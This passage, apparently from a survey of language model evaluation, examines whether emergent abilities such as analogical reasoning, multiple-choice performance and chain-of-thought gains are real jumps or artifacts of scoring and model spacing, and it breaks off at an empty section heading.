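
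Story analogies work the same way, with causes in place of letters. In one, a hunter shoots at a hawk named Karla with featherless arrows and misses. Karla realises that he wants feathers and gives him some, and he promises never to shoot at a hawk again. The solver then reads two stories about Zerdia, a country that makes computers, and its warlike neighbour Gagrach. In the first, Gagrach's missiles miss, Zerdia realises that Gagrach wants computers and offers to sell some, and Gagrach promises not to attack again. In the second, Zerdia sells Gagrach a computer in exchange for a promise of peace, and Gagrach attacks anyway. Both stories contain a sale, a promise and an attack, so matching events is not enough to tell them apart. Only the first has the same causal structure as the hawk story, in which a failed attack leads to an offer and the offer leads to a promise.

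### GPT-3 against university students

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared GPT-3 with people, mostly students at their own university, on four kinds of analogy problem. They tested the model zero-shot, meaning with no solved examples or training on the task. Their main model was text-davinci-003, a version of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions.

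| Task | What the solver does | GPT-3 compared with people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digit matrices | Complete a 3 × 3 grid of numbers | Better: odds ratio 1.88 when writing the answer, 6.27 when choosing among eight |
| Letter strings | Apply a change from one string to another | Better: odds ratio 1.76 |
| Verbal analogies | Complete "love is to hate as rich is to ..." | As good or better on three sets of questions, slightly worse on a fourth |
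| Stories | Pick the story with the same causal structure | Worse: odds ratio 0.37 |

The odds are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. If students got 60% right, an odds ratio of 1.88 would mean GPT-3 got about 74% right.

The digit matrices are the strongest evidence in the paper, because Webb and colleagues invented the format and GPT-3 can't have seen it before. Here is a made-up problem in the same format, with two rules:

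```
[5 2] [9 6] [4 8]
[4 6] [8 8] [3 2]
[3 8] [7 2] [ ? ]
```

The left-hand digits fall by one down each column, and the right-hand digits in each row are 2, 6 and 8 in some order, so the answer is 2 6. The problems that were hard for the students also tended to be hard for GPT-3. For example, both did worse on two-rule problems when one of the rules was a progression like the one in the left-hand digits.

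GPT-3 was weakest on the stories. When the stories shared no characters or setting with the original, as with Karla and Zerdia, its result was not statistically distinguishable from a coin toss (p = 0.065, which corresponds to 24 right out of 36). GPT-4 got 27 right. Webb and colleagues also gave GPT-3 a classic problem in which a doctor must destroy a tumour with rays that would harm healthy tissue at full strength. GPT-3 found the intended solution, several weak rays converging on the tumour, only after reading about a general who splits up his army to attack a fortress along several roads. This was an unscored demonstration.

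They gave no partial credit for written answers. For the matrices with answer options, they computed the average log-probability that GPT-3 gave to each option and took the option with the highest average as its choice. This gave them a graded measure for each of these questions, but only the choice counted towards the score.

### Two meanings of "emergent"

Webb and colleagues call the ability emergent because GPT-3 has it even though nobody trained it on analogies. Wei and colleagues use the word for an ability that smaller models lack. Neither usage is unusual. In *Emergence*, a review covering fields from physics to sociology, McKenzie (2025) treats novelty as the defining feature, meaning that a system has a property its parts lack. Sudden jumps and unpredictability often accompany novelty, but he notes that nobody has shown that they are necessary.

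Problems arise when a claim shifts from one meaning of "emergent" to the other. *LLM2IR* (2026), a paper on document retrieval, does this in one passage. It describes analogy as emergent because the ability arises "spontaneously at sufficient scale, without direct supervision", and adds that scores on tests such as the SAT analogies rise sharply only beyond some number of parameters.

The GPT-3 paper on analogies can't support a claim about model size, because the four GPT-3 variants it compares differ in their further training. Davinci is the base model. OpenAI then trained code-davinci-002 on computer code, text-davinci-002 on example prompts and responses, and text-davinci-003 on human ratings of responses. The code model did well on matrices and letter strings but scored near chance on verbal analogies, where the base model did relatively well. Webb and colleagues suspect that practice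 with the regular structure of code helped on the first two tasks. These results are evidence about training, and they also slightly qualify the zero-shot claim, since text-davinci-003 descends from the code model. GPT-4's better score on stories isn't evidence about size either, because OpenAI has not disclosed how large the model is.

The SAT analogies, 374 questions from an American college entrance exam, give better evidence about the effect of model size. In one question, the solver has to pick which of five word pairs has the same relation as "audacious is to boldness", and the answer is "sanctimonious is to hypocrisy". Guessing gives 20%. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, reports that the scores of GPT-3 models given solved examples rose from around 30% at 125 million parameters to 65% at 175 billion. On 374 questions, 30% is almost five standard errors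 above guessing, so even the smallest model had some of the ability. The rise averages 11 points per tenfold increase in size. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, the last step, from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters, added a little over 10 points. That is about the same rate, so these scores don't show the threshold that *LLM2IR* describes.

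In the GPT-3 results, the general ability to learn from examples in the prompt is a better candidate for emergence under Wei's definition than the ability to solve analogies. Solved examples raised the largest model's score on the analogies from 53.7% to 65.2%, while the smaller models gained little from them.

These questions may also require less reasoning than they seem to. *BERT is to NLP what AlexNet is to CV* (2021) found that plain word embeddings, which represent each word as a fixed list of numbers, beat the language model BERT on most sets of word analogies. The survey describes another study in which models seemed to ignore the first two words of an analogy and pick answers associated with the third.

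*ADAGE* (2026) tested four newer model families on analogies in several languages, with mixed results. On the Arabic questions, Google's Gemma 3 rose from chance at 270 million parameters to 70.1% at 27 billion, roughly linearly with the logarithm of size. Alibaba's Qwen 3 gained 20.8 points between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, then only 1.9 more up to 32 billion. On Amharic, most models stayed near chance at every size, probably because they don't know the language well enough. Someone with only the Amharic results might conclude that analogical ability had not yet emerged in models that solve Arabic analogies quite well.

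*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports that larger models were not reliably better at reasoning by analogy. Transformers with internal representations of width 64 almost never learned to do it, those with widths of 128 or 256 were more likely to, and those with a width of 512 had more difficulty again. The outcome also depended heavily on the training settings. With only one training run at each size, chance differences between runs could be mistaken for a missing ability or a sudden jump.

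### Scrambled alphabets

Letter-string puzzles have been on the web for years, so GPT-3 might have done well by imitating solutions it had seen. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that a zero-shot claim requires problems that are new to the model, and that nobody had ruled out that GPT-3 had seen similar ones. They rewrote the puzzles with a scrambled alphabet, which was printed in the prompt, and made some of the steps two letters long. The alphabet begins x y l k w b f z t n, so x y l k changes to x y l b, because b comes two places after k. GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six problem types, while students still did well. Its scores held up on the other two, removing a repeated letter and sorting, neither of which requires the solver to supply a letter that isn't already in the string.

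The logic is that of Patel and Pavlick's rotated worlds. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied it more systematically. They reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced letters with other symbols, and tested three OpenAI models and 263 people. On the ordinary alphabet, they got much the same results for GPT-3 as Webb and colleagues had. Averaged over all alphabets, the shares of correct answers were:

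| Generalizations in the problem | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| One | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Two | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Three | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models did worse as the alphabet became stranger, and worst with symbols. On the hardest problems, both people and models did badly with every alphabet, so those results provide little evidence about memory.

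Lewis and Mitchell altered the other tasks too. When they moved the empty cell of a digit matrix away from the bottom right-hand corner, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's went from 72% to 77%. Replacing the digits with symbols barely affected either. Memorised content alone does not easily explain these results. When the last cell is empty, the answer comes at the end of the text, and language models are trained to continue text, so the format may matter more here than familiarity with particular digits. On the stories, GPT-4 was right 18 times out of 18 when the correct story came first and 13 out of 18 when it came second. People scored 78% in both cases.

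In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the scrambled alphabets test something besides analogy. To find the letter two places after f, they argued, a model must work out f's position in the list, and language models are bad at counting. GPT-4 did significantly worse than people on these problems without code, but when they let it write and run code, which it used to look up positions, its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from people's.

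Lewis and Mitchell replied that nobody needs to know that b is the sixth letter to see which letter comes next. They had asked the models for the next letter directly, and GPT-4 was right every time, even for letters that had moved. Their reply is good for steps of one letter but weaker for steps of two.

The experiment with code is also flawed, because Webb and colleagues told the plain GPT-4 to give only the answer, while the version with code wrote out its reasoning at length. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the reasoning rather than the counting. Judging from their breakdown of the errors, GPT-4 with code still got only 40 of 60 problems right with steps of one letter and 30 of 60 with steps of two. It failed all 20 problems that required it to repair a sequence with one misplaced letter, though in 16 of them its answer followed a different rule that also fitted the example,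 much as i j k e does.

Current models have made much of this dispute outdated. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five models 1,200 scrambled-alphabet problems each. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 99.2% right with steps of one letter and 97.3% with steps of two, where people had scored 51.5% in the earlier work. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 came last, with 58.7% and 29.5%. Repairing a sequence was still the hardest task for several models, and Qwen3.8-27B got only 3% of those problems right with steps of two. That low score may partly reflect the scoring, which required an exact match and gave no credit for answers that followed a different valid rule. The problems have also been free to download since 2024, so a high score is now weaker evidence against memorization.

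### Why memory and scoring are separate questions

An ability can pass the scrambled-alphabet test and fail the test for the mirage effect, or the reverse. The first checks whether a model's success depends on familiar material, and the second checks whether its outputs improve smoothly with size while the score jumps.

Imagine a family of models that can read the order of letters off any alphabet in the prompt. The probability of the right letter climbs steadily from 0.2 in the smallest model to 0.6 in the largest. Scrambling the alphabet makes no difference, so the skill is general. But if each model always writes its most probable letter, accuracy may stay near zero and then rise sharply once the right letter becomes more probable than the main alternative. That jump is a mirage, because the underlying probability rises smoothly. Now imagine a second family in which only models above a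 certain size have memorized the order of the ordinary alphabet. The probability of the right letter jumps at that size, so the discontinuity is real, but scrambling the alphabet brings the score back down because the skill isn't general.

Lewis and Mitchell compared three models that differ in much more than size, and they scored each answer as right or wrong, so their results aren't evidence for or against the view that jumps in ability are a mirage.

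### What a mirage test for analogy would measure

The answer i j k m has four letters, but three of them are copies. If a model copies each letter with probability 0.99 and finds the successor with probability r, it gets the whole answer right with probability

0.99³ × r ≈ 0.97r.

This is almost a straight line in r, so the compounding that bends the curve for five-digit sums hardly matters here. A mirage is more likely to come from the setting that both Webb's and Lewis's teams used, in which the model always writes its most probable token. To check for this, testers can measure the probability of the full correct answer, and then of each letter given the correct letters before it, with the probability of the m serving as the measure of the analogy.

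Success rates also compound when a problem needs several rules. If a model applies each rule correctly with probability s, independently of the others, it solves a three-rule problem with probability s³. GPT-3's scores in Lewis and Mitchell's table roughly fit this pattern. If each generalization multiplied its success rate by 0.69, a figure chosen to fit the first and last rows, the scores would be 0.49, 0.34, 0.23 and 0.16. The observed scores are 0.49, 0.33, 0.19 and 0.16. People's scores don't fit the pattern because they halve at the first generalization and then fall slowly.

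Researchers should therefore split results by the number of rules and give credit for each rule applied correctly. This is easy with digit matrices, because each digit of the answer has its own rule. In the example above, the answer 2 8 gets the progression right and the other rule wrong. Scoring letter strings this way takes more judgement, but Lewis and Mitchell's sample of wrong answers suggests it would be worthwhile. Among errors on the simple problems, 6% of GPT-3's followed an alternative rule that fitted the example, compared with 22% of GPT-4's and 39% of people's, even though GPT-4 was less accurate than GPT-3.

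The test also needs a control, because a larger model may give i j k m a higher probability just because it has learned the alphabet. Each target string should appear once with the matching example and once with an example of a different rule. The difference in the log-probability of the right answer between the two cases measures the analogy's contribution. The same control would show whether a model completes verbal analogies by association with the third word.

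Gemma 3 would be a reasonable family to start with, since it comes in five sizes, its weights are public and its accuracy on at least one set of analogies starts at chance. The problems should use freshly scrambled alphabets and new matrices. If the jump is an artifact of exact-match scoring, the contribution of the analogy will rise steadily across sizes at which exact match is still near zero, and one-rule problems will improve before three-rule ones by about as much as the multiplication predicts. If the jump is real, credit per rule will stay at the control level and then rise suddenly, at about the same model size however many rules a problem has. Even that result would need to be repeated in more than one set of trained models, because outcomes in the *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* experiments varied so much with training settings. Confirming the jump would take several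 training runs at each size near it, which for models with billions of parameters is by far the most expensive part of the test.

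## Reasoning tests with multiple-choice answers

The mirage explanation for arithmetic depends on long answers, where one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. On most multiple-choice tests the answer is a single letter, so errors cannot compound. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) points out that exact match and partial credit give the same expected score when an answer has only one part. Yet several jumps on the 2022 list come from tests of this kind, which is why Wei and colleagues called the lack of partial credit "at best an incomplete explanation" of emergence.

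Three of these tests differ a lot in how much evidence they provide. The weakest evidence comes from a BIG-Bench task on logical arguments, where LaMDA stayed near chance up to about 27 billion parameters and then improved. The task has only 32 questions, so a model whose true accuracy is 30% could easily score 20% or 40%.

Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "bank" in "she sat on the bank" and "the bank was closed". The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models, when given one solved example, did no better than the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI's researchers thought the cause might be GPT-3's design or its training on predicting the next word, and suggested a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM then beat chance at 540 billion parameters without any such change. The next-largest PaLM model has 62 billion parameters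 and took about a ninth of the compute, so the jump again lies between two neighbouring points on the graph.

On MMLU, GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla all scored near chance up to roughly 10 billion parameters, and their largest versions, with 70 to 280 billion, did far better. The flat stretch can't be explained by too few questions, because MMLU has 14,042 four-option questions and the standard error of a score near chance is below 0.4 percentage points. For Gopher and Chinchilla, the rise was largest in the humanities and social sciences and smallest in science and mathematics. MMLU therefore tests knowledge at least as much as reasoning. The widely spaced model sizes are also a problem, since the largest Chinchilla used 66 times as much compute as the next largest.

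### How picking the top option creates a threshold

A multiple-choice score depends only on which option has the highest probability. Here is one question with four options and three imaginary models:

| Model | Right option | Wrong options | Loss | Brier score | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 0.24 | 0.27, 0.25, 0.24 | 1.43 | 0.77 | 0 |
| Large | 0.27 | 0.25, 0.24, 0.24 | 1.31 | 0.71 | 1 |
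| Large, with a tempting wrong option | 0.27 | 0.30, 0.22, 0.21 | 1.31 | 0.72 | 0 |

From the first row to the second, the right option's probability rises by 0.03 and accuracy goes from 0 to 1. In the third row, the right option's probability is still 0.27, but accuracy is 0 because a wrong option has 0.30.

For a jump on the whole of MMLU, many questions have to flip at about the same model size, and a bias that they all share could make this happen. Suppose that a family of models favours the letter A whatever the question. Each option starts with a weight of 1, the bias multiplies A's weight by 1.6, and knowledge multiplies the right option's weight by a factor that grows with size. Dividing by the total turns the weights into probabilities. If each letter is right equally often, the results are:

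| Knowledge factor | Average probability of the right option | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 25% |
| 1.7 | 0.36 | 100% |

The models answer A every time and score 25% until the factor passes 1.6, after which they get everything right. Real questions vary in difficulty, so accuracy would rise less abruptly, but the same effect could produce a mirage across a whole benchmark. Researchers could detect it, because the average probability of the right option would climb well above 0.25 while accuracy was still at chance.

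### Loss can improve without any skill

Wei and colleagues plotted the loss for six LaMDA tasks, three of which have multiple-choice answers. On all six, the loss was already improving while the ordinary score was still at chance. They took this to mean that small models were getting better in a way the score did not measure.

For those three, Wei and colleagues also plotted the average log-probabilities of the right and wrong options separately. As the models grew, the loss fell on both the right and wrong options. Wei and colleagues write that the log-probabilities decreased too, but a falling loss means a rising log-probability, and their explanation only makes sense if the log-probabilities rose.

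It may seem impossible for both to rise when the probabilities have to add up to 1. The explanation is that small models give extreme probabilities. Take a question with two options and a model that knows nothing. If it puts 0.99 on one option at random and 0.01 on the other, the average log-probability of the right option is

(ln 0.99 + ln 0.01) / 2 = −2.31,

and that of the wrong option is the same. A model that puts 0.6 and 0.4 on the options at random averages −0.71 for both. The loss has fallen from 2.31 to 0.71, but the second model is as ignorant as the first. It is only less confident.

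The improvement in loss is therefore poor evidence for a mirage on these tasks. The gap between the two log-probabilities is a better measure. It eventually opened up on all three tasks, and accuracy rose substantially over the same range of model sizes. This looks more like a real change than a scoring effect, but the evidence is limited. LaMDA has only three models above 10 billion parameters, and one of the three tasks has only 32 logical arguments, so a few extreme values can dominate its average of logarithms.

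### Why accuracy is hard to forecast

The lead author of the mirage paper later studied why scores on these tests are so hard to predict. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, tested five families of open models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. Pythia, for example, has eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and they used eight checkpoints of each (copies saved partway through training). They broke the calculation of a score into steps:

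1. Take the log-probability of the right option, out of everything the model could write.
2. Turn it into an ordinary probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of the listed options, which gives the right option's share.
4. Compute the Brier score from the shares, or give 1 for accuracy if the right option has the largest share and 0 if it doesn't.

After each step, they measured how closely the result for each question correlated with training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions after the first step. The second step can't change the order of the models, so rank correlations stayed the same. The third step cut the share of questions above 0.75 to 40%. Switching to the Brier score made little difference, but switching to accuracy reduced the correlations again. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

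Scores become harder to predict from compute mostly at the third step, where the wrong options enter the calculation. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.4 gets the question right if the other 0.6 is spread evenly over three wrong options, but gets it wrong if all 0.6 is on one of them. The probability of the wrong options also tends to rise with compute, but very unevenly, and can vary by several orders of magnitude for a given probability of the right option. These variations don't cancel out over many questions, because accuracy depends on whether a wrong option overtakes the right one on each question. A forecaster would have to predict the probability of every wrong option on every question, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether this is possible.

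The regular improvement behind the 90% figure doesn't necessarily support the mirage argument, because the first step has the same weakness as the loss in the direction task. If all the listed options become ten times as likely, the log-probability of the right one improves greatly, but its share of their total probability stays the same. Du and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier analysis of BIG-Bench, which found that the probability of right options rose smoothly on almost every task. In that analysis, the probability of wrong options rose as well, and the two diverged only at the end of training.

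The correlations also don't show the shape of the curve. A score that rises by tiny amounts and then jumps has a perfect rank correlation with compute, because each larger model still does better than the last. So the study explains why accuracy is hard to forecast, but it can't show whether a jump is real. It does weaken one hope people took from the mirage paper, that switching to a continuous metric such as the Brier score would make these tests predictable.

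### A tipping point that remains under graded scores

Du and colleagues designed their experiment to avoid the gaps between model sizes. They trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They trained the three main models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. Another 28 models had between 300 million and 6 billion parameters and were trained on at most 500 billion tokens.

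They plotted scores against pre-training loss, the cross-entropy loss on the training text, because size alone is a poor guide to how much a model has learned. For example, LLaMA with 13 billion parameters scores higher on MMLU than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, after training on more and better-filtered text. On all 12 of their tests, models with the same loss got about the same score, whatever their size.

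On eight tests, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. These tests covered trivia, common sense, reading comprehension and working out what a pronoun refers to, each in English and Chinese. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and maths word problems in both languages. On these, all three main models scored no better than guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, and then improved gradually. A loss of 2.2 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 11%. The 28 smaller runs stayed close to chance on all four.

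Du and colleagues then re-scored the checkpoints on the two exams with graded metrics. The average probability of the right option began to rise at the same tipping point as accuracy. It would have risen earlier if a shared bias had hidden steady progress, as in the example with the letter A. The Brier score improved before the tipping point, but only toward the guessing level of 0.75.

The Brier result is the weaker of the two. A model that puts all its probability on one option and is right 40% of the time has a Brier score of 1.2, far worse than 0.75, although its answers are clearly better than chance. So a score above 0.75 doesn't prove that a model is only guessing. The probability of the right option avoids this problem, because it would average 0.40 for such a model. Du and colleagues also argue that only the largest LaMDA model did better than chance in the mirage paper's Brier re-scoring,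 but this depends on their guess about how those scores were normalised.

For MMLU and C-Eval, these results make it hard to blame the metric for the flat stretch, but they don't show a discontinuity. In Du and colleagues' formula for an emergent ability, performance is zero above a certain loss and rises steadily as loss falls below that threshold, so the curve bends there but need not jump. This is better support for Wei's worry that emergent abilities can't be predicted from small models than for the idea that a skill appears all at once.

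Du and colleagues acknowledge that the figure of 2.2 also applies only to this mixture of text and this way of dividing it into tokens. A handful of long training runs can't show how much the threshold depends on chance. Chance may matter a good deal, since *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that repeated training runs formed separate clusters on MMLU even when scored by loss.

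### Knowing the answer and knowing the letter

A model that answers with a letter has to work out the answer and then match it to the right letter. In an example from *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a question about the colour of corn, the model must work out that the answer is "yellow", then match "yellow" to the letter A. Researchers call the second skill symbol binding, and *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) found that language models vary greatly in it.

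Graded scores on the letters miss the same knowledge that accuracy misses, so they can show the same tipping point. On four-choice questions, a model that knows many of the answers but can't match them to letters will give the right letter a probability of about 25% on average. Both accuracy and this probability will stay flat until the model learns symbol binding, the ability to match answers to letters, and then both will rise suddenly to reflect what it already knew.

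Du and colleagues' results count against this explanation. Scores on RACE, an English reading test with a prompt format similar to MMLU's, improved from the start. If the models answered both tests with letters, they could already match answers to letters while they were still guessing on MMLU. Du and colleagues think MMLU's questions are harder because they demand a wider range of knowledge.

A direct check would be to score MMLU by both of the methods described in *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models. In the first, the model sees options labelled with letters, and the tester compares the probabilities of the letters. In the second, the tester puts the text of each option after the question and compares the probabilities of the texts. If scores from the text method rose steadily across checkpoints where scores from the letter method were flat, the threshold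 would come from the letter format. The text method also has faults, since testers have to choose how to adjust for option length, and it can't properly handle "none of the above".

### Easy questions and hard questions

A flat average can also hide movement in opposite directions. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 open models on MMLU and sorted the questions into ten groups by difficulty. Their graded metric depends only on r, the right option's share of the probability on the listed options:

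score = −(1 − r)²

A perfect model scores 0, and one that gives every option 25% scores −0.56. Unlike the ordinary Brier score, this one doesn't change when probability moves from one wrong option to another.

Overall accuracy stayed flat up to about 3 × 10²² FLOPs, but scores within the difficulty groups changed. As compute increased, the score on the easiest questions rose, fell, then rose again, while the score on the hardest questions fell and later rose. These trends roughly cancelled out until the score on the easiest questions began its second rise, at about the scale where overall accuracy starts to rise. Wu and Lo found the same pattern, to different degrees, on five BIG-Bench tasks, including one on arithmetic and one on analogies.

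One of the hard questions, which begins "The second law of thermodynamics tells us that heat doesn't flow from", suggests why a score might fall before it rises. Models below the threshold gave the right answer, "cold to hot without external energy", an average probability of 0.18. They gave 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the "doesn't". A model that gets better at physics but still overlooks the negation will do worse on this question. For the easy questions, Wu and Lo point to double descent, a known pattern in which a network's test error falls, rises and falls again as the network grows.

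Part of the pattern follows from how the questions were sorted. Their difficulty was measured by the scores of the models below the threshold, and the same models' trends were then plotted. If those models score at chance overall, their scores must be above chance on the easiest group of questions and below chance on the hardest, even if they are only guessing. Sorting doesn't force the curves to bend as they do, but a bias that changes with model size could bend them.

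Their sample questions hint at such a bias. In the easy one, about support for the Social Security Act in 1935, the right answer is A, and the average probabilities for A to D are 0.44, 0.30, 0.17 and 0.09. In the hard one, the right answer is D. Two questions are weak evidence, but a bias toward early letters would make questions with answer A look easy and those with answer D look hard. Shuffling the options or measuring difficulty by people's scores would show whether the pattern persists.

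The results also bear more directly on the mirage argument. Under Wu and Lo's graded metric, scores on a BIG-Bench test of questions in Persian improved smoothly, although accuracy had jumped. Scores on MMLU and arithmetic still rose sharply past the threshold. The MMLU result agrees with Du and colleagues, but it comes from 56 models by many developers instead of one training set-up. It also covers the range of compute missing from the 2022 graphs. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the largest Pythia model took about 2 × 10²² FLOPs to train, which is below the MMLU threshold. Pythia's accuracy on MMLU was therefore unlikely to track compute in Schaeffer and colleagues' study.

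Wu and Lo then tried to predict the jump using only models below the threshold. They fitted one curve to the easy questions and another to the hard ones, extended both, averaged them and converted the result to accuracy. This method predicted the rise on MMLU, while a standard S-shaped curve fitted to accuracy did not. The test was easier than a real forecast, because they used the larger models' scores to locate the threshold and chose the type of each curve after seeing the trends. A successful forecast made before the larger models existed would be much more persuasive. It would also conflict with the part of Wei's definition that requires an ability to be unpredictable from smaller models, even if the jump were real.

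### With and without solved examples

The choice of prompt also affects what a test measures. Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024), in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models Just In-Context Learning?*, compared how models perform with and without solved examples in the prompt. Havlík reports that they concluded such examples are essential to the supposedly emergent abilities, which they attribute to "in-context learning, model memory, and linguistic knowledge". In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. On this view, a jump in accuracy on logical arguments may reflect how well models learn from examples, and is not evidence that reasoning has appeared.

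This objection differs from the mirage argument. In-context learning could itself appear suddenly, in which case the jump would be real but misnamed. GPT-3's results on the SAT analogies fit this possibility, because solved examples helped the largest model far more than the smaller ones.

The conclusion that the abilities are "not truly emergent" is harder to defend. Wei and colleagues defined most of them as abilities to do a task when given examples, so a test without examples addresses a different claim. A model that hasn't been trained to follow instructions may also fail without examples because it can't identify the task. The small GPT-2 models often failed to name any direction even with 20 examples, so removing the examples would hardly have made the test a better measure of their spatial reasoning.

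In Du and colleagues' results, all four tests with a threshold used solved examples in the prompt, but so did four of the eight tests that improved smoothly. Solved examples therefore don't produce a threshold on their own, though a threshold on harder tests may require them.

The choice of prompt can still change what researchers conclude about a particular model. With one solved example, GPT-3 was at chance on Word in Context. With several, it got about 55% on the development set, the questions researchers use while preparing a test. Someone who stopped there would have reported the beginnings of an ability, but the small advantage disappeared on the official test set.

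## Reasoning in many steps

A maths word problem can take four or five steps, and a mistake in any one of them usually makes the answer wrong. Errors can therefore compound across reasoning steps, as they did across digits in long sums.

### Chain-of-thought prompting and model size

In chain-of-thought prompting, the solved examples in the prompt include the intermediate steps, and the model imitates these examples on the new problem. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. An ordinary prompt includes only the answer, 11, while a chain-of-thought prompt also includes the steps that lead to it: 2 cans of 3 balls make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11.

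Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared the two kinds of prompt on several model families. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the percentages of right answers were:

| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LaMDA, 420 million | 2.6 | 0.4 | −2.2 |
| LaMDA, 2 billion | 3.6 | 1.9 | −1.7 |
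| LaMDA, 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| LaMDA, 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 | +2.5 |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 | +7.8 |
| GPT-3, 350 million | 2.2 | 0.5 | −1.7 |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 2.4 | 0.5 | −1.9 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 | −1.6 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 | +31.3 |
| PaLM, 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 | −0.8 |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 | +20.3 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 | +39.0 |

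The content of the steps mattered. When the largest LaMDA model wrote a row of dots before its answer instead of reasoning, it scored 6.4%, about the same as with no working. Writing the steps after the answer didn't help either.

Jason Wei also led the 2022 survey of emergent abilities, which put the threshold for this technique at about 10²³ training FLOPs, or roughly 100 billion parameters. The quantity that emerged there is the difference between two all-or-nothing scores, shown in the last column of the table. This difference becomes positive where one score's curve crosses above the other's, which can happen even when both curves are smooth.

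The threshold of 100 billion parameters is also not clear-cut. PaLM gained 20 points at 62 billion. On MultiArith, an easier set of problems that need several operations, even the 8-billion-parameter PaLM improved from 4.2% to 15.8%. The biggest jump in the table is between two GPT-3 models that differ 26-fold in size, and the largest GPT-3 model probably also differed from the smaller ones in its further training.

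Some of the harm to small models came from failing to give a usable answer rather than from bad reasoning. AQuA is a multiple-choice test with five options, so guessing gives 20%. The smallest LaMDA scored 23.5% when it answered directly and 8.3% with a chain of thought. On StrategyQA, where the answer is yes or no, the smallest GPT-3 model fell from 20.6% to 0.9%. Poor reasoning couldn't produce scores that low if the models still picked an option. Wei and colleagues noticed that small models often repeated themselves or never arrived at a readable answer. Off-topic answers caused the same problem in the colour task, and the remedy is again to report how often each model finishes and how accurate it is when it does.

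### Compounding over steps

Suppose a problem takes four steps and a model gets each one right with probability s, independently of the others. It then solves the problem with probability s⁴, as with the digits of a sum. If s rises evenly from 0.3 to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 as models grow, the share of problems solved rises from 0.8% to 6%, 24% and 66%.

Suppose that direct answers are right 5% of the time at every model size. Writing out the steps lowers accuracy until s reaches 0.47, then raises it slightly at first and greatly later. Someone who plots the difference will conclude that the technique starts to work at a certain model size, although nothing special happens to the models at that size.

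There is some evidence of hidden progress of this kind. Wei and colleagues had a Python program redo the arithmetic in the models' chains of thought. On MAWPS, a collection of mostly easy word problems, the 20-billion-parameter UL2 scored 16.6% with direct answers and only 19.1% with a chain of thought. With the arithmetic corrected it scored 42.7%, so for nearly a quarter of the problems UL2 had set up the calculation properly but got a sum wrong. On GSM8K, the correction only raised its score from 4.4% to 6.9%, so arithmetic slips don't explain why it failed there.

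In the survey, Wei and colleagues objected that harsh scoring of the final answer cannot explain why the intermediate steps suddenly become better than random. This is a good objection if the steps did improve suddenly, but neither of the 2022 papers measured whether they did. The chain-of-thought paper instead reports a check of some wrong solutions by hand. Of 50 by the largest LaMDA, 46% were nearly right, with a slip in calculation or a missing step, and the rest were seriously confused. Of 45 by the 62-billion-parameter PaLM, 20 misunderstood the problem, 18 left out a step and 7 had other faults. The 540-billion-parameter model fixed a substantial share of each type. These results show what kinds of errors the models make, but two sizes of PaLM can't show whether the improvement was gradual.

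There are theoretical reasons why steps might improve abruptly. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) treats reasoning as a random search through a network of learned skills, in which harder skills depend on simpler ones. In this framework, success on a task rises sharply once a model is large enough to have learned the required skills, and written reasoning can produce a jump on tasks where extra size alone brings no improvement. The jump with size would be real, but it follows from the paper's assumptions about how skills are organised. The framework therefore shows that a real jump is possible, but not whether word problems have one.

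### Scoring the steps

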